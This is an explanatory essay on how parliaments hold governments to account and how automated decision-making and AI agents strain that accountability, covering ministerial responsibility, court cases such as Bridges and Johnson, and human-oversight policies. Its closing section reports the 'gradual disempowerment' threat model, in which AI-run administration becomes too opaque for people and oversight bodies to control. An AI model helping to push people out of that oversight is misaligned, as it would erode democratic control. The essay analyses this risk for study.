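# Parliamentary accountability and advanced AI

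## How parliaments hold governments to account

Parliamentary accountability is the rule that people who use public power must explain themselves to an elected legislature, which can question them, judge what they did and impose consequences. These people are mostly ministers in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and mostly heads of departments and agencies in the United States. "Parliament" here means any elected national legislature, including the US Congress. The executive means the ministers, departments and agencies that carry out law and policy, and oversight means a legislature's monitoring of how the executive uses its powers and money.

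Parliaments' methods of holding governments to account developed around people and paper records. An official makes a decision, a file records it, and a minister can later send for the file. Software now does some of that work and AI could do much more of it, so it helps to know first what those methods are and how well they worked before.

### What counts as accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted to test whether people who exercise power in the European Union were accountable to anyone, so he made the definition narrow enough to exclude some arrangements. A department that publishes its data is transparent,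 but publication alone does not make it answerable to a particular forum. A consultation collects views before a decision but does not require anyone to justify the decision afterwards. A direct order controls officials without any exchange of reasons.

Giving account has three stages: informing, debating and judging. Answerability, which means giving information and reasons when asked, covers the first two. Usage varies a little. Bovens links the word to questioning, while *An Interactionist View of Accountability* links it to the duty to explain before any question is asked. Sanction belongs to the last stage and means a consequence the forum can bring about, such as dismissal, loss of funds, a changed law or public censure.

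Scholars disagree over whether a relation without sanctions counts as accountability. Bovens thinks it does not, but he requires only that consequences be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from providing information with nothing at stake. He defines consequences broadly. Having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can be one, and consequences can also be indirect. An audit office that exposes waste usually cannot enforce a remedy, for example, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. If embarrassment is enough, however, nearly any public grilling qualifies, so one has to ask in each case how much the actor stood to lose.

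Accountability concerns past actions, but it also influences future ones, because people who expect to be questioned adjust what they do. Much of its effect probably comes from this anticipation, which is the part outsiders find hardest to observe.

### The chain of delegation

Voters cannot run ministries themselves, so they elect representatives. In a parliamentary system, the representatives put a cabinet in office and can remove it. The cabinet's powers pass to individual ministers, who hand most of the work to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction. Civil servants answer to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at elections. As Bovens points out, everyone between the voters and the civil servants has two roles: a minister, for example, is a forum for civil servants and an actor before parliament.

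Political scientists analyse each link as a relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who performs it. The principal cannot watch the agent perfectly, which creates two standard problems, described in Asya Magazinnik's lecture slides for *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020). In adverse selection, the wrong agent gets the job because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows about itself. In moral hazard, the agent behaves badly once it has the job. Strøm, in *Delegation and accountability in parliamentary democracies* (2000), argues that parliamentary government may be particularly well suited to the first problem but is a less certain remedy for the second. Parties watch their politicians for years before making them ministers, but once they are in office, accountability tends to be ineffective and the system opaque. This argument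 is theoretical, while the later volume by Strøm, Müller and Bergman, *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2003), compares institutions across 17 West European countries. If Strøm is right, automation affects the stage at which parliamentary accountability is weaker, because software changes how people carry out a task after someone has delegated it.

In the US presidential system, voters elect the president and Congress separately, and departments answer to both. Congress cannot dismiss an administration because it has lost confidence in it. Short of impeachment, it holds the administration to account through legislation, funding and investigations. The US Constitution does not list oversight among the powers of Congress. *Congressional Oversight* (2016), from the Washington think tank Brookings, explains that the Framers considered this power implied and expected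 Congress to investigate those who govern, as the House of Commons did.

### Answering for a failure and resigning over it

Ministerial responsibility is the rule that a minister answers to parliament for what the department does, including acts the minister did not perform. In Britain, which has the best-known version, it was long only a convention. In 1997 both Houses passed resolutions that, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's report *The accountability of civil servants* (2012), turned it into a clear parliamentary rule that only Parliament can modify. The British government's *Ministerial Code* (October 2025) also requires ministers to account to Parliament for the policies, decisions and actions of their departments and agencies.

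Crichel Down is the most famous example of a minister resigning over acts he did not perform, but it is a poor one. In 1954 the agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned after an inquiry into how his ministry had disposed of a piece of land, and told the Commons that he took full responsibility for his officials' mistakes. *Ministerial accountability*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, presents him as having no knowledge of what his officials had done. But the Constitution Committee's report notes that Dugdale had taken a personal part in the transactions and appeared to have lost the confidence of his own backbenchers. David Allen Green argues in Prospect that it suited Dugdale to look as though he was taking the blame for others, and that the doctrine of ministerial responsibility served him as "a shield and not a sword".

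What the Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said in the same debate has lasted better. He sorted the cases into four:

1. An official carries out the minister's explicit order. The minister must protect the official.
2. An official acts properly within the minister's policy. The minister must protect and defend the official.
3. An official makes a mistake that touches no important policy and no serious claim to individual rights. The minister acknowledges it, accepts responsibility and promises to put it right, without exposing the official to public criticism.
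4. An official does something reprehensible that the minister did not know of and does not approve. The minister need not defend it, but remains responsible to Parliament for the fact that something has gone wrong, and only the minister can tell Parliament what happened.

The duty to answer holds in all four. How much blame the minister carries, and whether the minister should go, varies.

Parliament can get ministers to answer questions much more reliably than it can get them to resign. Under the *Ministerial Code*, a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament is expected to offer to resign, but the Prime Minister is the final judge of any breach. The Institute for Government's list of cases shows that resignations are only loosely tied to fault. Amber Rudd resigned as home secretary in 2018 after "inadvertently" misleading a committee about targets for removing illegal immigrants. Lord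 Carrington in 1982 and Estelle Morris in 2002 resigned although no prime minister had asked them to. In 2020, after an outcry over the results of A-levels, the English school-leaving exams, the head of the exams regulator and the top official of the education department both left under government pressure. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed, and Parliament had received no clear account of what had happened or who was ultimately responsible.

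The usual objection to ministerial responsibility is that departments are too large. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Commons Public Accounts Committee, told the Lords inquiry that the Home Office had 28 civil servants when the convention took shape and 34,000 in her day, and that no single minister could be accountable for so many. The Constitution Committee still upheld the convention. It reasoned that if ministers could decline to answer for decisions they had not taken personally, Parliament would learn nothing, and ministers would disown failures while keeping the credit for successes. It concluded that the rule "leaves no gaps". This is a strong argument about ministers' duty to answer, but it does less to ensure that they know what happened, since a minister can owe Parliament an answer for 34,000 people without knowing what some of them did. Philosophers use the term "responsibility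 gap" for cases where harm occurs and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible. Ministerial responsibility closes that gap only formally, by naming the responsible person in advance.

### What each instrument can compel

A written question obliges the minister to reply in writing. The member gets no follow-up, but the answer goes on the public record, so written questions are useful for getting figures. Ministers may withhold information when they judge that disclosure would not be in the public interest. Ministers answer oral questions in the chamber, and in Britain members can add supplementary questions on the spot. An urgent question can summon a minister who had not planned to appear, though none of these procedures can compel a good answer.

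Interpellation is a formal demand that the government explain itself, usually followed by a debate. In Finland, the government must respond within 15 days, and the debate is followed by a confidence vote that can remove it. In Germany, the debate may end with a resolution, but removing the government requires a separate motion.

Committees can question one witness at far greater length than the chamber can. Both ministers and officials appear before them. In Britain, officials do so under the Osmotherly Rules, government guidance first drawn up in 1980. Under these rules, officials speak as representatives of their ministers, and committees should not seek their personal judgement of policy. A committee can therefore question the person who knows what happened and hear only the department's position. Parliament has never formally accepted the rules. A change in 2014 made the official in charge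 of a major project directly accountable to Parliament for carrying it out, an exception that could matter for large software projects.

Parliaments can back their invitations with the power to summon witnesses and order documents. Congress issues subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over papers, and it can go to court when someone refuses, but the courts also set limits. *Investigating the investigators*, from the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, describes how the law changed in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over Donald Trump's financial records. Under an older ruling, *McGrain*, judges presumed that a congressional subpoena had a proper legislative purpose. The Supreme Court declined to extend that presumption in *Mazars*. Where a subpoena raises separation-of-powers concerns, judges must consider whether the purpose is adequate, the demand narrow enough,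 the factual basis sufficient and the burden on the executive acceptable. The ruling concerns only presidents, but it illustrates the general problem that litigation can wear down an investigation even when the law favours Congress. British committees, by contrast, rely more on custom than on courts, and many have asked for stronger powers to make officials attend.

Public accounts committees examine government spending after the money is spent. Britain created the first in 1861, and most legislatures of British descent copied it. An opposition member usually chairs the committee. The committees work from reports by the state's independent audit office, which give members facts that the department did not select and that they seldom get elsewhere. Some auditors now examine government AI in the same way. The top official in each British department is its accounting officer and must report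 to the committee on spending and efficiency, a duty that developed separately from ministerial responsibility. The government typically must reply to the committee's recommendations within two to six months, but it does not have to adopt them.

Control of money is a stronger but less precise power. The US Congress can refuse funds to a single programme or attach conditions to them. In a parliamentary system, however, the majority that votes on the budget also keeps the ministers in office, and a defeat on the budget usually amounts to a loss of confidence. Members rarely risk that over one department's conduct.

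A vote of no confidence ends a government. Some countries also let parliament remove a single minister this way. In Britain the Commons can censure a minister, but the Institute for Government points out that the vote has no formal effect and that the government controls most of the time available for such votes.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators have to decide where to direct their oversight. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of choosing, which it calls police patrols and fire alarms. On a police patrol, the legislature looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings, whether or not anyone has complained. With a fire alarm, it first sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups monitor agencies, for instance by giving them access to information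 and the right to challenge an agency in court, and then waits for complaints.

In Magazinnik's account of the argument, members of Congress prefer alarms because they want to be re-elected, so they seek credit and avoid blame. A patrol takes up their time and may examine much that no voter minds. An alarm comes from a constituent or group that already cares and has done the monitoring. Legislators therefore choose alarms, and since alarms take them almost no effort, they have no reason to neglect oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that the American bureaucracy was highly accountable to Congress, even though Congress seldom seemed to be inspecting it.

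The first half of that reasoning is more persuasive than the second. Congress does much oversight that no alarm prompted, which the model does not predict. Oversight also benefits all members, so each has some reason to leave the work to a colleague. Magazinnik contrasts the model with Rachel Augustine Potter's *Bending the Rules* (2019), which argues that agencies have the advantage of moving first, adapt to the procedures Congress imposes, and write rules that suit themselves.

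The evidence is patchy, but it suggests that Congress does less "police patrol" oversight than it used to. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarises a proposal for a new oversight office by Elaine Kamarck, who finds that Congress still responds to alarms but has grown less willing to patrol. MacDonald (2023) documents a long decline in oversight of the bureaucracy in one congressional committee's non-legislative hearings, and leaves open whether other committees' oversight also declined. The term "fire alarm" has also changed in meaning. Brookings uses it for oversight that starts when something has gone badly wrong and reached the news, whereas McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind complaint procedures, which give a much earlier signal.

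Either way, somebody has to report the problem. A claimant who does not know that a program scored her file cannot complain about the score. If the program treats thousands of people slightly worse than it should, perhaps none of them has a grievance large enough to take to a legislator.

### What parliaments already did badly

Party loyalty is the most obvious weakness. In a parliamentary system, most of the members whose votes are needed to punish a minister belong to the minister's own side, so the opposition can rarely do more than embarrass the minister. Members of Congress also tend to go easier on a president of their own party.

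Legislatures are also short of staff. Public accounts committees often lack the professional staff to work through long, technical audit reports. When the audit office is short of money, its reports can be years late, and by then the officials the committee needs to question may have left their posts.

Information asymmetry also gives an overseen body an advantage, because it knows more about its own conduct than its overseer does. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe how scholars divided over this problem because they started from different assumptions. Some assumed that officials use their expertise to mislead legislators, and concluded that delegating means abdicating. Others saw how much oversight legislatures do and assumed that it was enough. The truth probably differs from agency to agency.

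Even an honest department may be unable to say who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Several officials handle a decision, and people leave before anyone sees how it turned out, so an organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can respond by holding the organisation liable as a body, treating every member as answerable for the whole, trying to measure each person's share, or calling the person at the top to account and letting superiors question their subordinates. Parliaments mostly take the last approach, which saves them from having to trace who did what but makes them dependent on what the minister can find out.

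Anyone who claims that AI weakens parliamentary accountability needs to compare accountability under AI with oversight as parliaments have practised it, including these faults. A comparison with the textbook version would overstate the loss.

### Automated decisions and AI agents

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, recommend or prepare decisions about people. The older kind applies fixed rules. A programmer turns the regulations into code, for example by refusing a benefit to anyone whose income exceeds a limit, and a person who can read the code can say why a claim failed. In machine learning, developers instead supply records of past cases, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the recorded outcomes. The program can then score a new claim, for example on how likely it is to be fraudulent. Nobody wrote the rule that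 produces the score, and in a complex model, reading the numbers does not explain it.

Advanced AI means general-purpose systems that can do much of the work of skilled staff. Large language models, trained on very large amounts of text, can summarise a file, draft a letter or write code. An AI agent is such a model with access to tools. It receives a goal, takes a step such as opening a record or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next step. It can continue through a long task with little supervision. An agent could handle a case from beginning to end and write the explanations as well, whereas a scoring program is used at only one point in the case.

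### One refused claim, from the desk to the chamber

In an invented but ordinary case under British-style rules, a woman applies for a disability benefit. An official checks her identity and income against government records, which fixed-rule software can do fairly easily. The official then reads the medical evidence and decides that it is insufficient. At this step, a machine-learning score could influence the official, or an AI agent could read the evidence and refuse the claim with no official involved. Of all the possible replacements, this one probably matters most, because everyone higher up will have to explain the judgement made here.

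The woman receives a letter giving reasons. A language model could write it, and if a separate program made the decision, the letter might give sensible reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. She asks the department to reconsider, and a second official looks at the file. Software could do this too, but the second look would add little if the department used the same model for both stages. She can also appeal to a tribunal, but that is a legal forum outside the parliamentary chain.

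A constituent writes to her member of parliament about a problem with her benefits. A caseworker in the member's office notices that this is the fourth such letter in a month and drafts a complaint to the minister. An AI system could sort the post and write the draft. It might detect a pattern across hundreds of letters that no caseworker would see, or it might classify each one as routine. At the department, a correspondence team asks the benefit office for the file and prepares a reply for the minister to sign. An AI agent could do both in minutes.

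The reply does not satisfy the member, who tables a written question asking how many claims the department has refused on this ground and how many of those refusals tribunals overturned. Analysts extract the figures, policy officials draft the answer, and the minister's private office checks it. Software could do any or all of these jobs. When the member follows up with an oral question, officials write the minister's brief and try to predict the supplementary questions. A language model could do both. Parliament's rules still require the minister to answer in person, and the minister is accountable for whatever the brief contained.

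Suppose the supplementary question is simply why the department refused this woman. If officials handled her case, the minister can promise to look into it and have the question passed down to an official who remembers the deciding reason or wrote it down. If software handled it, the department may have to rely on a score, a log or an explanation that a model generated afterwards. A hurried official's note may also contain little explanation, so how much worse the software's record is depends on what the system recorded and whether anyone in the department can check it.

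If the answer reveals a fault, the minister orders a change. Where officials decide claims, thousands of them will need new guidance, and some will go on as before. A program needs only one alteration, perhaps by an outside supplier, and from the next morning it will apply the new version, including any mistake in it, to every claim.

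## The argument that automated government breaks the chain of answerability

The argument that automation breaks the chain of answerability combines several claims. Programmers settle policy questions in code that no legislator sees. The program then makes decisions that a statute gave to a person. When a legislator asks for the reasons, nobody can give them, because many people contributed to the system and its model is hard to interpret. And if the department has told an official to check the output, that official may be blamed despite having had little control.

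Each claim can be true without the others. A simple fixed-rule program may contain a policy choice that parliament never saw, even though any programmer could explain the program. A statute may properly authorise a model that nobody understands. The replies to the claims also differ, so each claim needs to be tested separately.

### Policy choices inside the software

Officials who apply a rule to individual people usually have some discretion in how they apply it. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that automation moves this discretion to the people who design the software. In a "system-level bureaucracy", the designers decide cases in advance by choosing which records the program consults and what it does with them, and officials at the counter no longer decide individual cases.

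Some of these choices are plainly political. Police in Durham, England, used a program called HART to predict which people would reoffend. According to *Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021), HART favours cautious errors, so it overestimates the risk a person poses more often than it underestimates it. That may be sensible, but somebody had to decide how many harmless people the police should treat as dangerous in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

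Other choices look technical until they harm someone. Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, falls as a claimant's monthly earnings rise. To make the calculation easy to automate, the government counted all pay received during the month, regardless of when the claimant had earned it. If an employer moved payday to avoid a weekend, two salaries could arrive in one month and sharply reduce that month's benefit. Lord Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, recounts that the government defended the rule in *Johnson* (2020) by citing the need for a simple calculation for millions of claimants. The Court of Appeal held that the rule was irrational.

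*Johnson* is good evidence that the needs of software can shape policy, but it fits poorly with the claim that such policy escapes Parliament. The rule was in the Universal Credit Regulations, which are public and which ministers make under powers from Parliament. Legislators could have read it, and the claimants could point to it in court. A choice that appears only in code is harder to find. Paul Miller, the Ombudsman of New South Wales, expects mistakes in translating law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful automated decisions. He explains in *A New 'Machinery of Government'?* that such a mistake can repeat across thousands of cases without being obvious to any one of the people it affects.

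Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, trace a "deficient scrutiny problem" through the life of a British government system. While a department designs or buys software, there is little sign that anyone checks it against data protection, equality and human rights law. Outsiders may not even know about the purchase. In March 2020 the National Health Service gave the American company Palantir a £1 contract for a Covid data store through a fast-track procedure that required no published tender. The contract became public only after privacy campaigners asked questions, and its extension cost £23.5 million.

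Parliament does not examine a program before the department starts using it, although a bill with the same effect would be debated and voted on. Someone may challenge the program in court once it is in use, but judges may accept the government's account of the software without looking at the details, and even a ruling for the claimant may leave the system's wider faults in place. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards argue that the main harm is that the government could be breaking the law without the public ever finding out.

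The comparison with a bill makes the old system look a little better than it was, because Parliament never voted on most of the manuals and circulars that officials used to decide cases either. But an official can depart from a manual when a case does not fit it, whereas a program applies its rule until somebody changes it, so a bad choice in code can do more damage.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards also acknowledge that Parliament could pass a law giving itself a role before deployment, if the political will existed. Select committees can already inspect systems afterwards, though they have little power to stop or alter them. Much of the deficiency therefore exists because British governments usually control their own majorities, which was true long before software. The evidence on courts is thinner and comes largely from challenges to pandemic measures, not all of which involved automated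 decisions.

### Powers that statutes give to people

A statute that creates a power says who may use it, often a minister or a senior official. Miller explains that the holder must be a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a corporation that can bear legal obligations. A computer system is neither, so nobody can delegate the power to it.

In *Carltona* (1943), an English court held that officials may use a minister's powers on the minister's behalf, and the law treats their decisions as the minister's own. Almost all everyday government in Britain depends on this principle. According to Casale, the principle is justified because the minister remains responsible for what the official does. The minister's duty to answer to Parliament is therefore part of the legal reason for letting officials decide.

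Whether the *Carltona* principle extends to software is unsettled. Miller thinks its logic is broad enough to cover some uses of software, but warns that the principle rests on necessity. Ministers need officials because they could not do everything themselves, so it is not enough that a program would be quicker or cheaper.

Casale argues that courts should treat the use of a machine-learning program like the use of a subordinate, and then apply the limits that judges have developed for subordinates:

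- Some decisions are too serious to hand over. In *Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that an order to intern the Irish republican Gerry Adams was so momentous that the Secretary of State had to make it in person.
- The subordinate must be senior enough. In *Oladehinde* (1991), two immigration inspectors could issue notices of intention to deport because they were suitably qualified and each had more than 20 years' experience.
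- The minister must remain accountable for the subordinate. In *Bourgass* (2015), the Supreme Court found that prison authorities could not extend solitary confinement in the minister's name, because their link with the ministry was too loose.

Under this approach, a judge would ask whether the department was entitled to hand the decision to a model, and would not need to know how the model reached it. The analogy works better for seriousness than for seniority, because a program can be consistently wrong, although Casale suggests that consistent output might substitute for years of experience.

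Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, whose work on American law Casale discusses, doubt that courts would treat a program as a delegate. They argue that a program has no interests of its own, that officials still specify what it should do, and that agencies may lawfully use measuring tools. Casale replies that a learning program can go beyond its instructions and change as new data arrive. Some systems do, but many models stay fixed after training until somebody updates them. The official who approves a fixed model has more control over it than Casale acknowledges.

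The law is stricter about discretionary powers. When parliament leaves an outcome to someone's judgement, that person must make the judgement. Miller describes Australian immigration cases in which courts overturned decisions because the decision-maker had too little time even to read the papers. That standard rules out fully automating a discretionary decision, and it also rules out an official approving a program's output without reading it.

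Automation may leave a citizen with no decision to challenge. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian court held that a decision requires a mental process as well as an outward expression of it. A computer-generated letter might therefore not count as a decision in law.

These doubts explain the demand for express authority. Perry and Smith (2014), in *iDecide*, argue that officials should not infer a power to automate from their power to act through other people, and that legislation should grant it openly. Melissa Perry is a justice of the Federal Court of Australia, so her view carries some weight there. Miller cites similar advice from Australia's federal ombudsman, who considers the authority beyond doubt only if legislation specifically provides for it.

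Section 62 of Australia's Road Vehicle Standards Act 2018 allows computer programs to take decisions under the Act, and the law treats these as the decisions of the office-holder who has the power. If a program refuses an application to import a car, the office-holder has legally refused it, so both the applicant and parliament know whom to question. Without the clause, the applicant could argue that nobody with the power to refuse had done so.

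Such a clause supplies a responsible person but no explanation. Miller points out that legislation of this sort can change the official's job from deciding cases to installing and maintaining a machine that decides them. A committee would then learn more by asking who tested the machine and what error rate the department accepted than by asking why one application failed. A general clause also gives parliament only one vote, before anyone knows which programs will follow. Requiring the department to return to parliament for each important system would do more for accountability.

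### When nobody can give the reason

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for a harm only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict what the machine will do once it has learned from data.

Automation in government adds to what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Ministers choose the policy, a supplier builds the model, other agencies provide the data and a caseworker acts on the result. Each can truthfully say that the outcome depended on someone else. The supplier is especially hard to hold to account, because its staff are outside the civil service and it may claim that the code is a trade secret.

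Complex models are opaque, which makes the cause even harder to find. HART contains 4.2 million decision points, many of which depend on others, according to Casale. In a 2019 lecture, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, Lord Sales warned that people who cannot understand or inspect such systems lose the power to criticise and control them, and that this weakens democratic control. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards note his proposal for an "Algorithm Commission" to advise government, Parliament and the courts.

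In his 2025 lecture, Sales repeats the worry about opacity but is more hopeful about the law. English public law developed around individual officials and later adapted to large departments. He thinks it may be able to adapt again, though he expects it to be harder this time.

Human reasoning is opaque too. Sales observes that officials may act on a whim without realising it, and that an official with a heavy caseload cannot check each decision for consistency with all the earlier ones. The reasons in a refusal letter are an official's account of her own thinking, and she may have found them after deciding to refuse. Investigators cannot rerun her decision, but they can run a program again on the same case with one fact changed, such as the applicant's nationality, and see whether the result changes.

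An official still has some advantages as a witness. Questioners can ask her what she meant and whether she considered some other fact, and she can admit that she was wrong. Her hidden prejudices also affect fewer people than a fault in a program that handles every case.

Software could record decisions better than an official can remember them. Sales lists a good audit trail as a benefit of automation, if designers build one and officials can understand it. Years later, a log could still show what data the program had, which version was running and what it produced. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards object that there is no paper trail for the programmers' choices, and that even a documented choice may not explain a particular result. Departments can fix the first problem by keeping minutes of design decisions, but the second remains for complex models.

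*Bridges* (2020) suggests how a public body can answer for a model that it cannot interpret. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued. The Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their equality duty because they had not checked, either directly or through independent verification, whether the software had an unacceptable racial bias. The manufacturer's assurance was not enough. The court also found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. It did not have to work out how the software recognised faces to reach these conclusions, and a parliamentary committee could ask about the same matters without knowing how the model works.

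A minister can also be politically responsible for a program's error when no one is morally to blame for it. Parliament can demand an explanation and a remedy without first proving that the minister controlled or foresaw the error. Ministers already answer for officials' unauthorised acts in this way, and the same reasoning covers a program. However, if the department cannot establish what went wrong, the minister can apologise or resign but cannot tell Parliament what needs to change. For parliaments, then, the responsibility gap is mainly a lack of information. Departments can narrow it by testing programs, keeping records and demanding access in their contracts with suppliers.

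### The official who checks the output

Many governments promise human oversight of automated decisions. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 official documents on such oversight, including laws, bills and guidance. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, and others stress that officials are free to disagree with the program. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defines it precisely. Green reviews research on how people use automated advice and concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect.

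People often trust such advice too much. Casale cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants were 97 per cent accurate without an automated aid and 59 per cent accurate when they relied on a faulty one. Green describes police in London who judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

When people do overrule a program, they often make the decision worse. American judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining the program's output does not reliably help, because an explanation can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

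Some of the findings are positive. Green notes that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors, and that people can do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the program's suggestion. Most of this research concerns risk scores and similar predictions, and all of it predates today's AI agents. An official who oversees an agent has to check a long series of steps, which is probably harder than checking a single prediction.

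Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, the companies behind the software blamed its operators, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

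Courts can reinforce this pattern when they treat the presence of a human as sufficient. *When AI Starts Making Administrative Decisions*, a note from the Canadian law firm Torkin Manes, describes a work permit case in which the court rejected the argument that the use of AI had been unfair and noted that an officer had made the final decision.

Detroit is a single case, and experiments are a better test of whether people shift blame in this way. Ministerial responsibility also discourages scapegoating, because a minister who blamed a caseworker for following the department's own program would break Maxwell Fyfe's rules. But ministers do not always follow such conventions, as the officials' departures after the 2020 exam results suggest.

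Britain has relaxed its restriction on solely automated decisions. Sales explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confines the prohibition to decisions based on special categories of data, such as medical records. In other cases, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. If Green is right about oversight, the old rule protected people less than it seemed to, but the new one depends on individuals noticing that something has gone wrong and having the time and knowledge to complain.

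### Checking systems before and after they go into use

Express authority settles who may automate a decision, but it does not ensure that the system is fit for use. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards therefore propose a single compulsory impact assessment, during design or before purchase, covering data protection, equality and human rights. The government could not use a system that failed the assessment. This would put the burden of proof on the government and its suppliers, who know far more about the system than a claimant does. It would also give a parliamentary committee something to examine while changes are still fairly cheap.

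Britain could copy existing models for these assessments. Canada uses a questionnaire, and the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) gave departments until April 2020 to comply with its rules on automated systems. The Netherlands has a method that maps risks to human rights. Nobody has settled which body should run the assessments in Britain, and Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards mention a parliamentary committee as one possibility.

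Assessments can easily become a formality. British procurement guidelines already recommend them for AI, but Sales reports criticism that public bodies don't have to follow such guidance and may disregard it under pressure to save money. South Wales Police carried out a data protection assessment of their facial recognition system, but Casale recounts that it failed to consider the rights of people who were not on the watchlist, and that this came out only because somebody sued.

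A completed assessment might even help a government avoid responsibility. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards suggest that one benefit of assessments is that a government which took proper precautions could show it should not bear responsibility for later harm. That may be fair in a legal claim about due care, but in Parliament it would weaken the existing rule that a minister answers for a failure however careful the department was.

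Green wants agencies to justify any use of an algorithm in a written report, with evidence that any human checks on it work, and to wait for the public to review and approve the report before using it. A parliament could take on part of that role, though members who had approved a system might be slower to criticise it later. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards warn that in Britain, parliamentary scrutiny of a system's design could also limit what judges may examine afterwards, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament.

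Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards want algorithmic audits of systems already in use to inform judicial review, in which courts decide whether a public body acted lawfully. An auditor would study the program's code and data and how officials use it. The government already has a duty of candour, which requires it to give the court a full and accurate account of the relevant facts. Under the proposal, that account would include the audit's findings, and technical experts would help the judge interpret them. The litigation over Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, suggests that courts can find faults when they get this kind of evidence.

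Sales also expects judges to fill gaps, because Britain has no general statute on AI. He thinks their rulings will correct past mistakes and guide officials in future. *Bridges* supports this view, since any police force that buys similar software now knows that it must test for racial bias. But judicial review needs a claimant who knows enough to sue. The government may also resist disclosure on grounds such as national security, or because people who understood the system could game it.

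Judicial review makes the government answer to judges, and only indirectly to elected members. It may produce a fuller account than Parliament can get, since a member who receives an incomplete written answer cannot appeal to a judge. Members can use whatever a judgment puts on the public record, though this may come years after the decisions were made.

### Telling new failures from old ones

Conceptual argument can identify where a department might be unable to explain a decision, but it cannot establish how often this has happened or whether software was the cause. Governments lost files, withheld information and used their majorities to protect ministers long before they automated anything. In some cases, a program may have left evidence that exposed a failure sooner than paper records would have.

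Real cases can help to separate these possibilities. If opacity is the main problem, investigators should find that ministers and officials tried to answer but could not, because nobody could reconstruct what the system had done. If officials instead knew about a fault, or had legal advice about it, and did not tell parliament, better explanations of the model would not have helped much. The complexity of the software also matters. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, wrongly assumed that welfare claimants earned their income evenly over time, and a legislator could have seen the mistake without technical training.

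## The argument that democracy needs people who can refuse

A parliament has no army or tax office of its own. When it votes to remove a government or to stop funding a programme, the vote takes effect only because ministers, officials and soldiers act on it. A department could therefore explain every automated decision it makes and still ignore what parliament thinks of them.

Some researchers argue that advanced AI could remove the reasons for taking such votes seriously. Their argument has four steps:

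1. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, do the country's work and mostly obey the law without force. This gives governments a reason to accept a parliament that can overrule them.
2. Governments also need officials and soldiers to carry out their orders, and these people can testify, leak, delay, resign or refuse.
3. Advanced AI could do so much of the work that governments would no longer depend on either group.
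4. Parliament would then keep its procedures but lose its power, because ignoring it would cost the government little.

The claims about citizens and officials describe the past and the present, so historical cases can test them. The claim about AI is a forecast, and the conclusion about parliament adds a second forecast about how politicians would behave once they had the choice.

### Governments that need their citizens

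*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens influence the state visibly, by voting and taking part in consultations, and less visibly, by paying taxes, staffing its offices and serving in its army. Because the state needs these contributions, it has to keep citizens reasonably educated and willing to cooperate. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than elections. It draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their populations for money, labour and soldiers. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated troops had a reason to fund schools and extend political rights.

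AI could weaken a government's reason to invest in its citizens. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's output, the government could fund itself by taxing AI profits, and its revenue would depend much less on whether citizens were healthy or skilled. Sharing the profits with citizens would not restore their influence, because they would be living on payments from a government that no longer depended on them.

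All of this could happen without anyone plotting it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival states do, because software costs less than staff, and because AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

The paper also claims that automated administration would become too opaque to oversee. People might need more AI to review its decisions. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Oversight bodies would still exist, but they might struggle to control the systems that carried out policy.

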